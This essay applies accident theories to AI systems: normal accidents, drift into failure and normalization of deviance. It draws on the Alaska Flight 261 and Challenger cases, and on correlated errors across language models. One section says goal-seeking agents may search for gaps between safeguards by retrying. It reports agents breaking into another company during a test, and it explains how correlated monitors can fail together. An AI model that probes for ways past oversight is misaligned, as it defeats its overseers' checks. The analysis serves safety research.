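Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned Perrow's two properties into a rating method. The user first chooses a "target", meaning something in the world that the AI can affect. Four ratings then estimate whether people could step in before an accident:

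- how long an output takes to affect the target
- how well people can see what is going on inside the system, from 0 to 5
- how often somebody looks at it when nothing seems wrong
- how easily an operator can correct a failure, from 0 to 5

The user also estimates the worst damage that a malicious person in control of the AI could do. Coupling and complexity together give the risk of a system accident:

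| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | medium | high | catastrophic |
| **Medium** | low | medium | high |
| **Low** | low | low | medium |

Williams and Yampolskiy tried the method on a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It acts within seconds and its owner may not look at it for weeks, but anybody can switch it off and sweep the floor by hand, so it scores 5 for correctability. Its movement around the house has medium coupling and moderate complexity, which gives a medium risk of a system accident. They estimated the worst possible damage at about $200. Before they finished the paper, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. They acknowledge in a footnote that this was more harm than they had thought possible.

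The refund agent's rating depends on the choice of target. If the target is one customer's refund, the worst damage is £200 and the interactions are linear, so the rating is low. If the target is all the refunds paid over a weekend, the rating has to account for customers who talk to their neighbours and a monitor that checks conversations one at a time. The system is then complex and highly coupled. Williams and Yampolskiy advise users to repeat the rating for targets of very different sizes. This would help, but users would still have to realise that customers might talk to their neighbours.

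One clear advantage of the method over Perrow's chart is that users rate a system before they know its accident record, which Perrow may not always have done. The ratings are still matters of judgement, and Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the difference between linear and complex is subjective. But researchers could use them to test Perrow's theory fairly on deployed agents that have not yet had accidents.

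### Many firms, few models

When hundreds of firms build their products on one model, a fault in that model can reach all of them. Kolt and colleagues warn that safety failures may be correlated across otherwise unrelated firms. This makes the economy more complex in Perrow's sense, because he lists shared connections among the features that produce unexpected interactions.

Many firms using the same AI model does not by itself make the economy tightly coupled. If the model misreads the same kind of invoice at 500 firms, all 500 make the mistake, but one firm's mistake does not cause another's. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) blurs this distinction by using "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar. The two problems need different remedies, since using more varied models would reduce shared faults and adding slack would reduce coupling.

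Tight coupling arises where the firms' systems act on one another. Kolt and colleagues give the example of programs that predict house prices, influence what people pay and then use those prices for their next predictions. In financial markets such loops can run very fast, and Maas fears similar loops between opposing military systems. In most other businesses, one firm's error still has to pass through a person or a slow process before it affects the next firm's decision. Kolt and colleagues accept that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks.

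Each firm may have a good reason to choose the same model as its competitors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a result by the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker but leave everybody worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would. Choosing the shared model is a small compromise on the scale of an economy, but no firm can see that it has made one.

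Using different models gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from a random choice among three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models from different companies gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of cases when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using one of those models as a backup for the other would have added almost no protection.

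The same researchers simulated a job market of 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20 per cent got none. Some of the agreement between models is harmless, because a person who is badly suited to a job should do poorly with every firm. But if the models all underrate the same applicant by mistake, no firm will interview that person.

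Researchers dispute how similar the models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. These high correlations don't establish that the models forecast alike, because each error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, so a surprising event pushes all three errors in the same direction even if the forecasters have nothing in common. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any such measurement depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one compares.

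The comparison of wrong answers is less open to this objection, although some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Shared errors matter for coupling because Perrow's loosely coupled systems survive partly through substitutes. A firm can change its AI supplier in an emergency, but if the best models fail on the same cases, the new model will have the same fault. The economy of firms that rely on AI therefore seems complex and, outside finance and some infrastructure, still fairly loosely coupled, but it has fewer real substitutes than the number of suppliers suggests.

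### Faults built in before use

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that Perrow and the high reliability school both start their analysis too late, because the decisions that matter most for military software come years before an accident, when officials order it and contractors design it. The US military has usually bought software in a fixed sequence from specification to testing, so the people who will use it try it only near the end, when changing the design costs too much.

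His clearest example is a Patriot battery that failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, during the Gulf War. The battery's computer had run for so long without a restart that a timing error had made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on that long. The system was complex and tightly coupled, but neither property explains the failure, which happened because nobody checked with the crews how they used the computer.

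Other cases are more mixed. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the ship's crew reported that the plane was descending when it was actually climbing. By one reconstruction, the ship's computer had given the airliner a new tracking number and reassigned the old one to an American plane landing on an aircraft carrier, so crew members who asked about the old number were told about the wrong plane.

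This is a very good example of what Perrow meant by an unexpected interaction. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen the danger and made the computer announce any change of number. Both can be right because, as at Three Mile Island, the people at the controls could not have understood in a few minutes what the manufacturer could have worked out in advance.

Ding chose three accidents that other writers had explained with the older theories, which makes his test harder to pass, but all three are American. His example of good practice comes from a single 17-day operation, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where programmers in contact with the users of the flight-planning software fixed an overloaded system within 12 hours. He also accepts that bad procurement may be why an army ends up with a complex, tightly coupled system, so his theory often adds an earlier cause to Perrow's without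 replacing it.

His argument applies well to AI, because training is part of development. The software company introduced the refund agent's fault in June, when it added customers' ratings to the training score, four months before anybody lost money. AI developers hear from their users much sooner than the makers of the Patriot did, but the electricity supplier that used the agent had no say in its training. A firm in that position may see a problem clearly without being able to change its cause.

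### Parts that search

Perrow's theory assumes that failures combine by chance, as when two valves happen to stick at the same time. An AI agent, however, pursues a goal and may try another route when something blocks it. If a safeguard blocks it, the agent may end up searching for gaps between safeguards, even though nobody intended this. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, an incident that a later section discusses further.

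*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes capability failures, in which a system is not good enough at its task, from goal-related failures, in which it may be very good at pursuing something people did not want. The parts in Perrow's account fail only in the first way, and improving them makes accidents rarer, whereas improving an agent that pursues the wrong goal can make accidents more likely.

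A simple calculation shows why searching matters. Suppose that three independent safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. A blind fault gets past all three only if they fail together, which happens once in a million times:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose an agent can try as often as it likes and keeps its progress whenever one safeguard fails. It needs an average of 100 attempts for each safeguard, or 300 in all. If the first failed attempt stops the agent, its chance of getting past all three is one in a million again. When a part of the system can search for a way past the safeguards, the response to a failed attempt can matter more than the number of safeguards.

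Williams and Yampolskiy anticipated some of this in 2021, when they advised anyone who deploys an AI with complex goal-seeking behaviour to use standard computer security, as if against "a weak human adversary". They had little evidence of harm at the time. Of the 92 incidents in a public database, they found only two in which the AI itself could be seen as malicious: a computer opponent that exploited a bug in a video game, and a set of programs that kept undoing one another's edits on Wikipedia. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the low count is weak evidence about current ones.

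The contrast with Perrow's systems is only partial, because the people in those systems also searched for workarounds. Ding describes how the crew of the American destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017, had regularly disabled a touch screen that could change the rudder by accident. The ship's commander was used to running the navigation system in backup mode, which removed some built-in safeguards. They were trying to do their jobs with an awkward machine. An AI agent that gets round a check to finish its task is doing something similar, although it can make many more attempts in an hour.

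An agent's search for gaps also changes what designers can foresee. They cannot list every way three valves might fail together, but they can assume that a capable agent with a reason to find a gap will eventually find it. An accident that results is less surprising than the ones Perrow describes, and in that sense less "normal". It supports his view that adding safeguards will not remove the danger, but for a different reason.

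### Safeguards with a shared cause of failure

The figure of one in a million also depends on the three safeguards being independent. Suppose instead that 1 time in 1,000 some shared cause disables all of them at once. It might be a type of input that all three misread because they use copies of the same model. The chance of joint failure is then

1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/999

This is about a thousand times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

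Testing the safeguards one at a time will probably miss this, because the shared cause raises the failure rate of each safeguard only from 1 in 100 to about 1.1 in 100. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take roughly 40,000 tests of one safeguard. Testing all three together requires far fewer tests, since 3,000 joint tests give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one joint failure, provided that the shared cause turns up in the tests as often as it does in use.

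Software engineers have found that independence is hard to achieve. Some had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. As the engineering writer Jack Ganssle recounts, they gave the same requirements to 27 programmers and ran each program a million times. Many of the programs failed on the same inputs, and the results ruled out independence with 99 per cent confidence. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, extra versions may add some safety but do not multiply it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could establish independence for software that must almost never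 fail.

Those programmers were at least different people, whereas copies of one AI model have the same parameters and so tend to share whatever faults training left in them. A monitor from another company is better but not fully independent. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade one another's answers, each grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company.

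Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether different methods for making AI safe fail under the same conditions. They compared seven methods, including training on human feedback and having two AI systems debate each other before a human judge, against seven conditions in which a method might fail. One was a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Another was that developers would be unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires, which could undermine almost any method. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses, though with notable differences. Their analysis was theoretical, and they left out monitoring and evaluations, which may fail in other ways.

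Dung and Mai also conclude that, when adding a safeguard, whether it shares a cause of failure with the existing ones can matter more than how often it fails on its own. In the example of the three safeguards, adding a fourth that fails 1 time in 100 but is exposed to the same shared cause leaves the chance of joint failure at about 1 in 1,000. Adding one that fails 1 time in 10 but is unaffected by the shared cause reduces it to about 1 in 10,000. A company that compared the two by testing each alone would therefore choose the less effective addition.

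## Drift into failure through small, accepted steps

Pressure to cut costs can also be a shared cause of failure, because it can weaken several safeguards over the same years even if they have no parts in common. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought this explained many industrial disasters. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) cites court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works and the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. He read them as showing that the organisations had moved steadily towards an accident while trying to be cost-effective in a competitive market, rather than that independent failures had happened to coincide. Chernobyl, a Soviet power plant, had no competitors, but a plant can be under pressure to produce without a market. Perrow did not count Bhopal and Chernobyl as normal accidents, so he and Rasmussen were partly explaining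 different events.

### Work between three boundaries

Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the business loses too much money to survive; beyond the second, people have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Inside the space, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and they vary their methods to suit the day's conditions. He compared these variations to the random movements of molecules in a gas.

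Managers push the work away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to do it with less effort. Together, these pressures turn random variation in how the work is done into a drift towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter this drift, but in Rasmussen's view only while they last.

People may not notice that they are getting closer to the safety boundary. A hazardous system usually has several defences, so weakening one has no visible effect. Whether a shortcut is safe also depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences, which the person taking it seldom knows. Rasmussen therefore expected defences to decay wherever cost pressure dominates.

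His example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The ship had become less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, passenger managers had let too many people aboard, and truck companies had sent overweight loads. Operations managers had moved the ship to a route with a different kind of berth and put the crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure had changed. Each of these people was trying to run one part of the business cheaply, and none could see the whole operation. After these changes, one person's act was enough to start the accident.

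Rasmussen doubted that preventing the act that triggered an accident would have helped much, because some other ordinary variation in behavior would very likely have caused one later. This holds only if nobody restores the safety margins in the meantime, which companies sometimes do, especially after a near miss.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 when the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had designed the joints so that the seals would not fail. But according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an overview of research on drift, the seals had suffered damage on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. Engineers kept track of the damage, and because no accident followed, people at NASA came to feel it was not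 dangerous. Managers approved waivers that let the shuttle keep flying. Challenger's last launch took place on an unusually cold day, and the seals performed worse than before and then failed completely.

In Vaughan's account, the people at NASA had become so used to the damage that they no longer regarded it as a deviation, although it far exceeded what their own safety rules allowed. They were not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives, because they judged the damage on each flight by the damage they had accepted on earlier ones.

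The flight record was much weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 flights without one would still have been more than a third.

In 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and damaged its heat shield, and the shuttle burned up on its return. Earlier flights had also lost foam, which the design did not allow for, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. The investigators suggested that NASA had drifted in the same way as before Challenger. Columbia is better evidence for Vaughan's theory than Challenger, because she had described the process seven years before the Columbia accident. But both accidents happened at NASA, and her theory could not have identified the foam as the next problem.

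### Practical drift

Snook studied the 1994 helicopter shootdown over Iraq, which killed 26 people, and used the term practical drift for "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Procedure writers cannot foresee every situation, so people adapt the procedures. If an adaptation works, they repeat it, and after enough repetitions without trouble it seems legitimate.

Rasmussen also noticed how far normal work departs from the rules. Civil servants can disrupt their office without walking out by following every instruction to the letter.

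In Iraq, the helicopter pilots made an operational error, the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft partly failed, and the fighter pilots communicated poorly with each other and with the air controllers. The different American forces in the area were also poorly coordinated. This suggests a danger that is hard to see from inside any one group. A helicopter unit and a fighter squadron may each have habits that work well for years, until the two have to rely on each other.

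### Dekker's five features

Sidney Dekker brought this work together in his 2011 book *Drift into Failure* and combined it with ideas from the study of complex systems. His examples range from Challenger to the 2008 collapse of the American housing market. Engineering Ideas' reader's notes on the book, *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, list five features of drift.

Drift starts with scarcity and competition. An organisation never has enough money, time or staff to do everything as safely as it could, so it has to make trade-offs.

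An organisation drifts into failure in small steps. Each step differs little from current practice, and the success of the last one seems to justify the next. Dekker warns that past success in a complex system does not guarantee that the same operation will be safe in future.

Drift is also sensitive to early conditions. A minor decision made when the system was much simpler can make a later failure possible, long after people have stopped thinking about that decision.

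Dekker uses "unruly technology" to mean technology that does not behave quite as its designers expected, and so creates uncertainty. The shuttle's seals are an example. The damage to them varied and nobody fully understood it, which left room for a reassuring interpretation.

The last feature is the contribution of the protective structure, the regulators, auditors, safety teams and procedures meant to stop an organisation from becoming unsafe. Dekker thinks this structure can help cause the failure. A regulator's approval gives a change authority it would not otherwise have, and the regulator may rely on the company it oversees for information.

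### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Dekker's main case is the crash of an Alaska Airlines MD-83 jet into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, which killed all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that keeps the aircraft level. A motor tilts this wing by turning a long screw inside a nut. The nut is made of a softer metal, so its threads gradually wear away. Mechanics grease the screw to slow the wear and track it by measuring "end play", which is how much the screw and nut can move relative to each other.

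The figures below show how often the airline did each job. They come from *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air crashes. The airline was setting the end play check interval in months by 1988 and the greasing interval in months from 1996, so the later figures in flight hours are approximate.

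| Year | Hours between greasings | Change | Hours between end play checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | −29% | |
| 1988 | 1,000 | +100% | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | +20% | |
| 1994 | 1,600 | +33% | |
| 1996 | 2,550 | +59% | 9,550 |
| 2000, after the crash | 650 | −75% | 2,000 |

The greasing interval grew fivefold in nine years, but the steps were not especially small, since one of them doubled the interval. The first change in the table made greasing more frequent. So the case fits Dekker's description of small steps less well than its reputation suggests.

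The airline's staff could overlook the size of these changes because many of them came as part of a package. In 1996 the airline extended a major inspection, the C check, from every 13 months to every 15, after reviewing the records of five aircraft from a fleet of about 40 to justify the change. Mechanics measured end play at every second C check, so the interval between those measurements grew too, although nobody had considered it separately. It grew by 15 per cent in months, but by 49 per cent in flight hours, because the aircraft were flying much more each month than in 1988. Much of the increase in flight hours needed no decision, because heavier use had already stretched the old 13-month interval from about 3,200 flight hours to about 4,100 by 1996.

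The manufacturer had also lengthened its recommended greasing interval. Douglas specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours in 1964 and later recommended every 600 to 900. In 1996 new guidance allowed 3,600 hours, and the airline used this to justify its own extension. The people who wrote the new guidance had not considered the earlier recommendation, and nobody had consulted Boeing's design engineers or told them about the change.

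Dekker's other features are easier to find in the case. One early condition was the original design, which left the aircraft with no backup if the nut lost its threads. Douglas expected the part to last 30,000 hours and at first recommended no regular checks for wear. The technology was also unruly. By 1967, airlines had reported six nuts wearing about six times as fast as expected. Douglas changed the materials and introduced the end play check, but the NTSB later found that mechanics could not measure end play reliably with the part still on the aircraft.

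The protective structure included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines and had accepted the longer intervals. The NTSB found that the FAA had accepted them without good reason and that its surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002).

### A warning in 1997

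In September 1997, a mechanic and an inspector in Oakland measured the jackscrew end play on the aircraft that later crashed. It was 0.040 inches, exactly the permitted limit. Douglas had once expected only 0.0265 inches after 30,000 hours, and this aircraft had flown fewer than 18,000. One of the staff later said, "I have never come across any jackscrew that was worn to that extent."

They recorded a plan to replace the nut, but the airline did not keep the part in stock, and the paperwork cited an instruction for a different model of aircraft. A night shift wrote "PANIC" in its notes on ordering parts and added that Tuesday's departure looked doubtful. The following night, the lead mechanic crossed out the plan because 0.040 inches was within the limit, and ordered a new measurement. His colleagues measured 0.033 inches five times in a row. The aircraft left at three in the morning on 2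 October. It crashed 28 months later, before the next end play check, which was due at 30 months.

The lower reading was still a poor reason to wait, because at the expected wear rate of 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours, the end play would have exceeded the limit by the next check, reaching about 0.043 inches. The tool may also have been unreliable. After the crash, investigators found that none of the airline's home-made tools for this check met Boeing's requirements, and some gave readings up to about 0.005 inches lower than Boeing's own tool. The airline disputed that it had used a home-made tool in 1997.

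These events fit poorly with Dekker's view that people inside the system do not see the traces of drift as warnings. At least two people noticed something unusual, wrote it down and proposed the right remedy. Their colleagues then judged the reading by the official limit, without asking how long the nut had to last.

### How much did the longer intervals matter?

The NTSB found that greasing every eight months had been enough for the airline's other MD-80s, a family of aircraft that includes the MD-83. The screw on the crashed aircraft had been due for greasing only four months earlier, yet investigators found no effective grease on its working surface. The passage that should have carried grease to the threads was plugged with dry residue, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*. The mechanic responsible for the greasing thought it took about an hour, but Boeing estimated four and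 a half hours. Investigators concluded that mechanics had skipped or badly done that greasing and at least one other.

The NTSB named insufficient greasing as the cause of the wear and listed the longer intervals and the FAA's approval of them as contributing factors. The longer greasing interval made a missed greasing more dangerous. If mechanics miss two greasings in a row, a screw goes 1,500 hours without fresh grease when the interval is 500 hours, and 7,650 hours when it is 2,550.

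A comparison with another airline supports the NTSB's finding. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported what airlines found when they inspected their aircraft of this type after the crash. Alaska had reportable problems on 6 of its 34 aircraft. US Airways, which greased the jackscrew just as rarely, had none on its 62. If the six problems had fallen at random among the 96 aircraft, the chance of all six being Alaska's would have been about 1 in 700. Something besides the greasing interval must have differed between the airlines, and the quality of the greasing is the obvious candidate.

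### The moving baseline

One rule in Alaska's maintenance programme could have allowed drift through small steps, because it limited the size of each extension but not the total. The airline could lengthen some intervals by up to 10 per cent without the FAA's approval if it could produce supporting data on request. The 10 per cent applied to the current interval, so ten extensions could stretch 1,000 hours to almost 2,600. The airline's major extensions were larger than 10 per cent and did not depend on this rule.

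The same arithmetic applies to a safety margin. Suppose that a company makes ten changes, and that each gives up 10 per cent of the margin that remains. The share of the original margin left at the end is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The company has lost 65 per cent of its margin, although no reviewer saw a loss above 10 per cent. A reviewer who compared current practice with the original design would have seen a loss of 41 per cent by the fifth change.

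A margin that shrinks in this way never reaches zero, so drift alone does not cause the accident. The accident happens when an ordinary disturbance exceeds the remaining margin. Suppose one disturbance occurs each week, the sizes of the disturbances follow a bell curve, and the original margin is four standard deviations above the average size.

| Changes made | Margin left | Average time between accidents |
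|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 600 years |
| 1 | 90% | 120 years |
| 3 | 73% | 11 years |
| 5 | 59% | 2 years |
| 10 | 35% | 12 weeks |

The first change makes accidents five times as frequent, but the chance of a year without one falls only from 99.8 to 99.2 per cent, so a year without an accident is almost no evidence that the change was safe. These figures assume that disturbances follow a bell curve, and the risk could rise more slowly if they don't. But whenever accidents are initially rare, a company can multiply its risk several times before the increase is visible in its accident record.

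### The argument and its critics

The argument for drift has four premises:

1. Scarcity and competition push an organisation to give up safety margin in return for gains that are easier to measure.
2. People judge each change against current practice, not against the original design.
3. Most changes are not followed by an accident, and people take this as evidence that the changes were safe.
4. The protective structure does not reliably stop the process, because it shares the organisation's information and some of its pressures.

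The conclusion is that margins will shrink until an ordinary disturbance causes an accident, even if nobody makes a large mistake.

The evidence from Flight 261 supports all four premises to some degree. But the conclusion also assumes that the forces that restore safety margins are weaker than those that erode them. Alaska greased its screws more often after 1987, though only for about a year, and major accidents usually make a whole industry more careful, at least for a time. Commercial aviation is highly competitive, yet it has become very safe. So drift is a tendency that other forces can hold back or reverse, though cases chosen because they ended in disaster cannot show how often those forces succeed.

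Critics also object that drift is visible only in hindsight. Once investigators know how an accident ended, they can easily find a series of steps leading to it. In December 1997, for example, Alaska switched to a different grease. The NTSB ruled out the new grease as a cause, and laboratory tests found slightly less wear with it than with the old one. But required signatures were missing from the form, the manufacturer had not finished its tests, and the FAA's inspector for the airline did not know whether anyone there had noticed the change. If the new grease had caused the wear, the switch would look like a perfect example of drift.

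Dekker largely accepts this point. He wrote in 2004 that "maintaining safety outcomes may be preceded by as many procedural deviations as accidents are." The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel went further, arguing that variation in how people work usually leads to "a drift to success" as they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Dekker also describes small departures from earlier practice as part of normal adaptation, in a passage that a forum user quoted in *The emergence of confused consensus*.

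Defenders can reply that drift involves more than broken procedures. *Rasmussen and practical drift* points out that it also includes changes in how people perceive risk and what they prioritise. Defenders can also say that people inside an organisation lack hindsight, and that the theory is meant to explain why each step made sense to them at the time. These are good replies to anyone who thinks the people involved must have been careless, but they do not help a manager who has to decide today whether a particular change is adaptation or drift.

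### Could the theory be wrong?

Nearly every organisation has scarce resources, changes in small steps and has a past it cannot undo. An investigator can therefore say that an organisation drifted into failure if it has an accident, and that it adapted well or has not finished drifting if it does not. For example, a supporter of the theory could say that US Airways' long greasing interval had used up safety margin that the airline happened not to need. This may be true, but the supporter could have said the same whatever the inspections had found.

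Dekker's publisher presents the book as offering a vocabulary for managing drift. A vocabulary can be useful without making predictions, since people who know the term "drift" may be more likely to ask what the original interval was. But Dekker also makes the stronger claim that drift is the greatest remaining risk in very safe industries such as aviation. This is a claim about how accidents happen and could be false, so a useful vocabulary isn't enough to support it.

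Researchers could test the theory of drift into failure by measuring safety margins before they know the outcome. They might follow twenty airlines for ten years, record every maintenance interval in flight hours, and check whether margins shrink fastest where cost pressure is strongest and reviewers look only at current practice. If margins moved up and down without any trend, or if accidents were just as common where margins had not shrunk, that would count heavily against the theory. The records for Flight 261 show that margins can be measured this way, at least when mechanics can check how worn a part is. An attitude, such as NASA's toward damaged seals, would be much harder to measure.

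### Who is responsible?

According to Code Arcana's *A review of Drift Into Failure* (2016), Dekker argues that no single faulty part explains a disaster of this kind and that looking for one root cause is a mistake. The obvious objection is that if everyone contributed a little and each step was reasonable, nobody seems to be responsible for the deaths.

Rasmussen gave a good reason to be wary of blaming individuals for accidents. People rarely follow rules exactly, so an investigator can nearly always find someone who broke one by doing what everyone else did. Punishing that person leaves the pressures on everyone else unchanged.

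But when several parties share responsibility, each can still be clearly at fault. The NTSB identified a greasing job done badly, an extension approved without good reason and a regulator that had neglected its duties. The NTSB's acting chairwoman said the FAA had "failed miserably". The managers who extended the C check could have examined the end play interval separately, since they pulled two other greasing tasks out of the package and kept them at shorter intervals. The theory explains why they did not think to do so, but that does not necessarily excuse them.

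John Stoop, another safety researcher, wants to abandon the idea of drift. In *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018), he argues that people who explain an accident by drift judge real decisions against an imagined standard of perfect rationality. He calls drift a "mystifying construct" that leaves out engineering design, democratic participation and the social and economic reasons why organisations optimise.

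The last of these complaints seems unfair to Rasmussen, whose model starts from economic pressure. The complaint about design is stronger. The NTSB described the loss of the nut's threads as a single failure that could destroy the aircraft, and its report considered designs that would stay safe after that failure. With such a design, the same badly greased screw might have caused only an expensive repair and a delayed flight. An account of fifteen years of maintenance decisions can make the accident look like a management problem, when engineers could have removed the danger in the 1960s.

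### Downer's reading of Challenger

In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, John Downer (2019) disputes what "deviance" could have meant to the engineers at NASA, arguing that Vaughan's own evidence allows a rival interpretation. In a complex machine, many things normally differ a little from what the designers predicted, and before the accident the engineers could not have known which of these differences mattered. On this reading, the case of the damaged seals is closer to what Downer calls an epistemic accident, in which people act on a belief that is well founded but false.

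In Vaughan's reading, NASA had a sound standard and gradually stopped applying it, whereas in Downer's, the standard could not separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. If Downer is right, engineers who had treated every departure from the standard as an emergency would never have launched anything.

Downer's argument explains why damage on 14 flights did not cause alarm. But the engineers could tell that the damage was a deviation without knowing that it was dangerous, because they had designed the joint so that its seals would not fail. They could have treated the damage as a sign that they did not understand the joint. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. Their data were too thin to convince the managers, which supports Downer, but they had identified the right anomaly and the right reason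 to fear it. His argument therefore fits the earlier flights better than the decision to launch.

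## Drift in AI development and deployment

Vaughan and Dekker studied organisations with decades of written procedures, whereas the companies that build the most capable AI models are at most a little over ten years old and write their own safety rules as they go along. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that these companies already show the pattern that preceded the loss of Challenger. They think the drift happens within the safety work, so a company could complete every test and review it has promised and still move towards a disaster.

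Another case, besides Challenger and Three Mile Island, is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design and added software that pushed the nose down to correct the resulting change in handling. During development, Boeing gave this software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and its staff judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the safety certification that the FAA was supposed to oversee.

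### Four mechanisms and their evidence

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research, and claim that all four now operate at once in AI companies.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. "Normal Accidents, Drift into Failure and Rational Accidents in Advanced AI" argues that people who urge caution at an AI company now have to prove that a release is dangerous, just as engineers at Morton Thiokol had to prove that the Challenger launch was. The paper cites four works for this claim, but three of them appeared between 2014 and 2018, before the present race to sell chatbots and agents, so those three can hardly document its effects. Press reports are more direct evidence. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

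False assurance from past success means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Each model that goes into use without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI expected that most releases would need few new safeguards beyond those already in place, which is one way a moving baseline can begin. But a footnote counters false assurance by warning that some new dangers may call for strong safeguards even though the harm has never happened.

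Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could act on it, without anybody hiding anything. In AI, the evidence is mostly testimony from former employees, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all worked at OpenAI. Barkett and colleagues say that several such accounts describe standards eroding over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. These witnesses are well informed, but people who are satisfied with their employer's standards seldom say so publicly when they leave, so the accounts cannot show how common the experience is.

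The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies define, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft. The word "erosion" fits aviation better than AI, because the FAA had real authority over aircraft before it handed so much of the work to Boeing, whereas AI has never had an equally powerful regulator.

The same difficulty affects the whole comparison, because people can normalise a deviation only if there is a standard to deviate from. A company's safety framework is the closest thing to a written standard in AI, so its revision history is a natural place to look for drift.

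### A test for learning and drift

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved little. They argue by analogy with three disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and the analogy cannot show how often such dynamics end in disaster. A worrying anomaly in an AI model is often hard to distinguish from normal behaviour, whereas engineers could inspect an O-ring. AI developers are also far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. Most importantly, the departures and revised policies are consistent with drift, but equally consistent with organisations learning and adapting under difficult conditions.

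They propose distinguishing learning from drift by looking at many revisions over time. If developers are learning, rule changes should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become more precise or stricter. If developers are drifting, changes should follow competitors' actions, the rules' language should grow more permissive, and provisions that let a company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched.

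Dates alone will not settle much, because competitors do something newsworthy almost constantly. Suppose that rivals release an important model every three weeks on average, at random times. The chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before any given rule change is

1 − e^(−30/21) ≈ 0.76

About three quarters of revisions would closely follow a rival's release even if every company ignored its rivals. Even ten consecutive revisions with this timing would favour drift over coincidence by only about 15 to 1, and neither large developer has made many more than ten major revisions. The content of a revision and the reasons given for it are more informative than its date.

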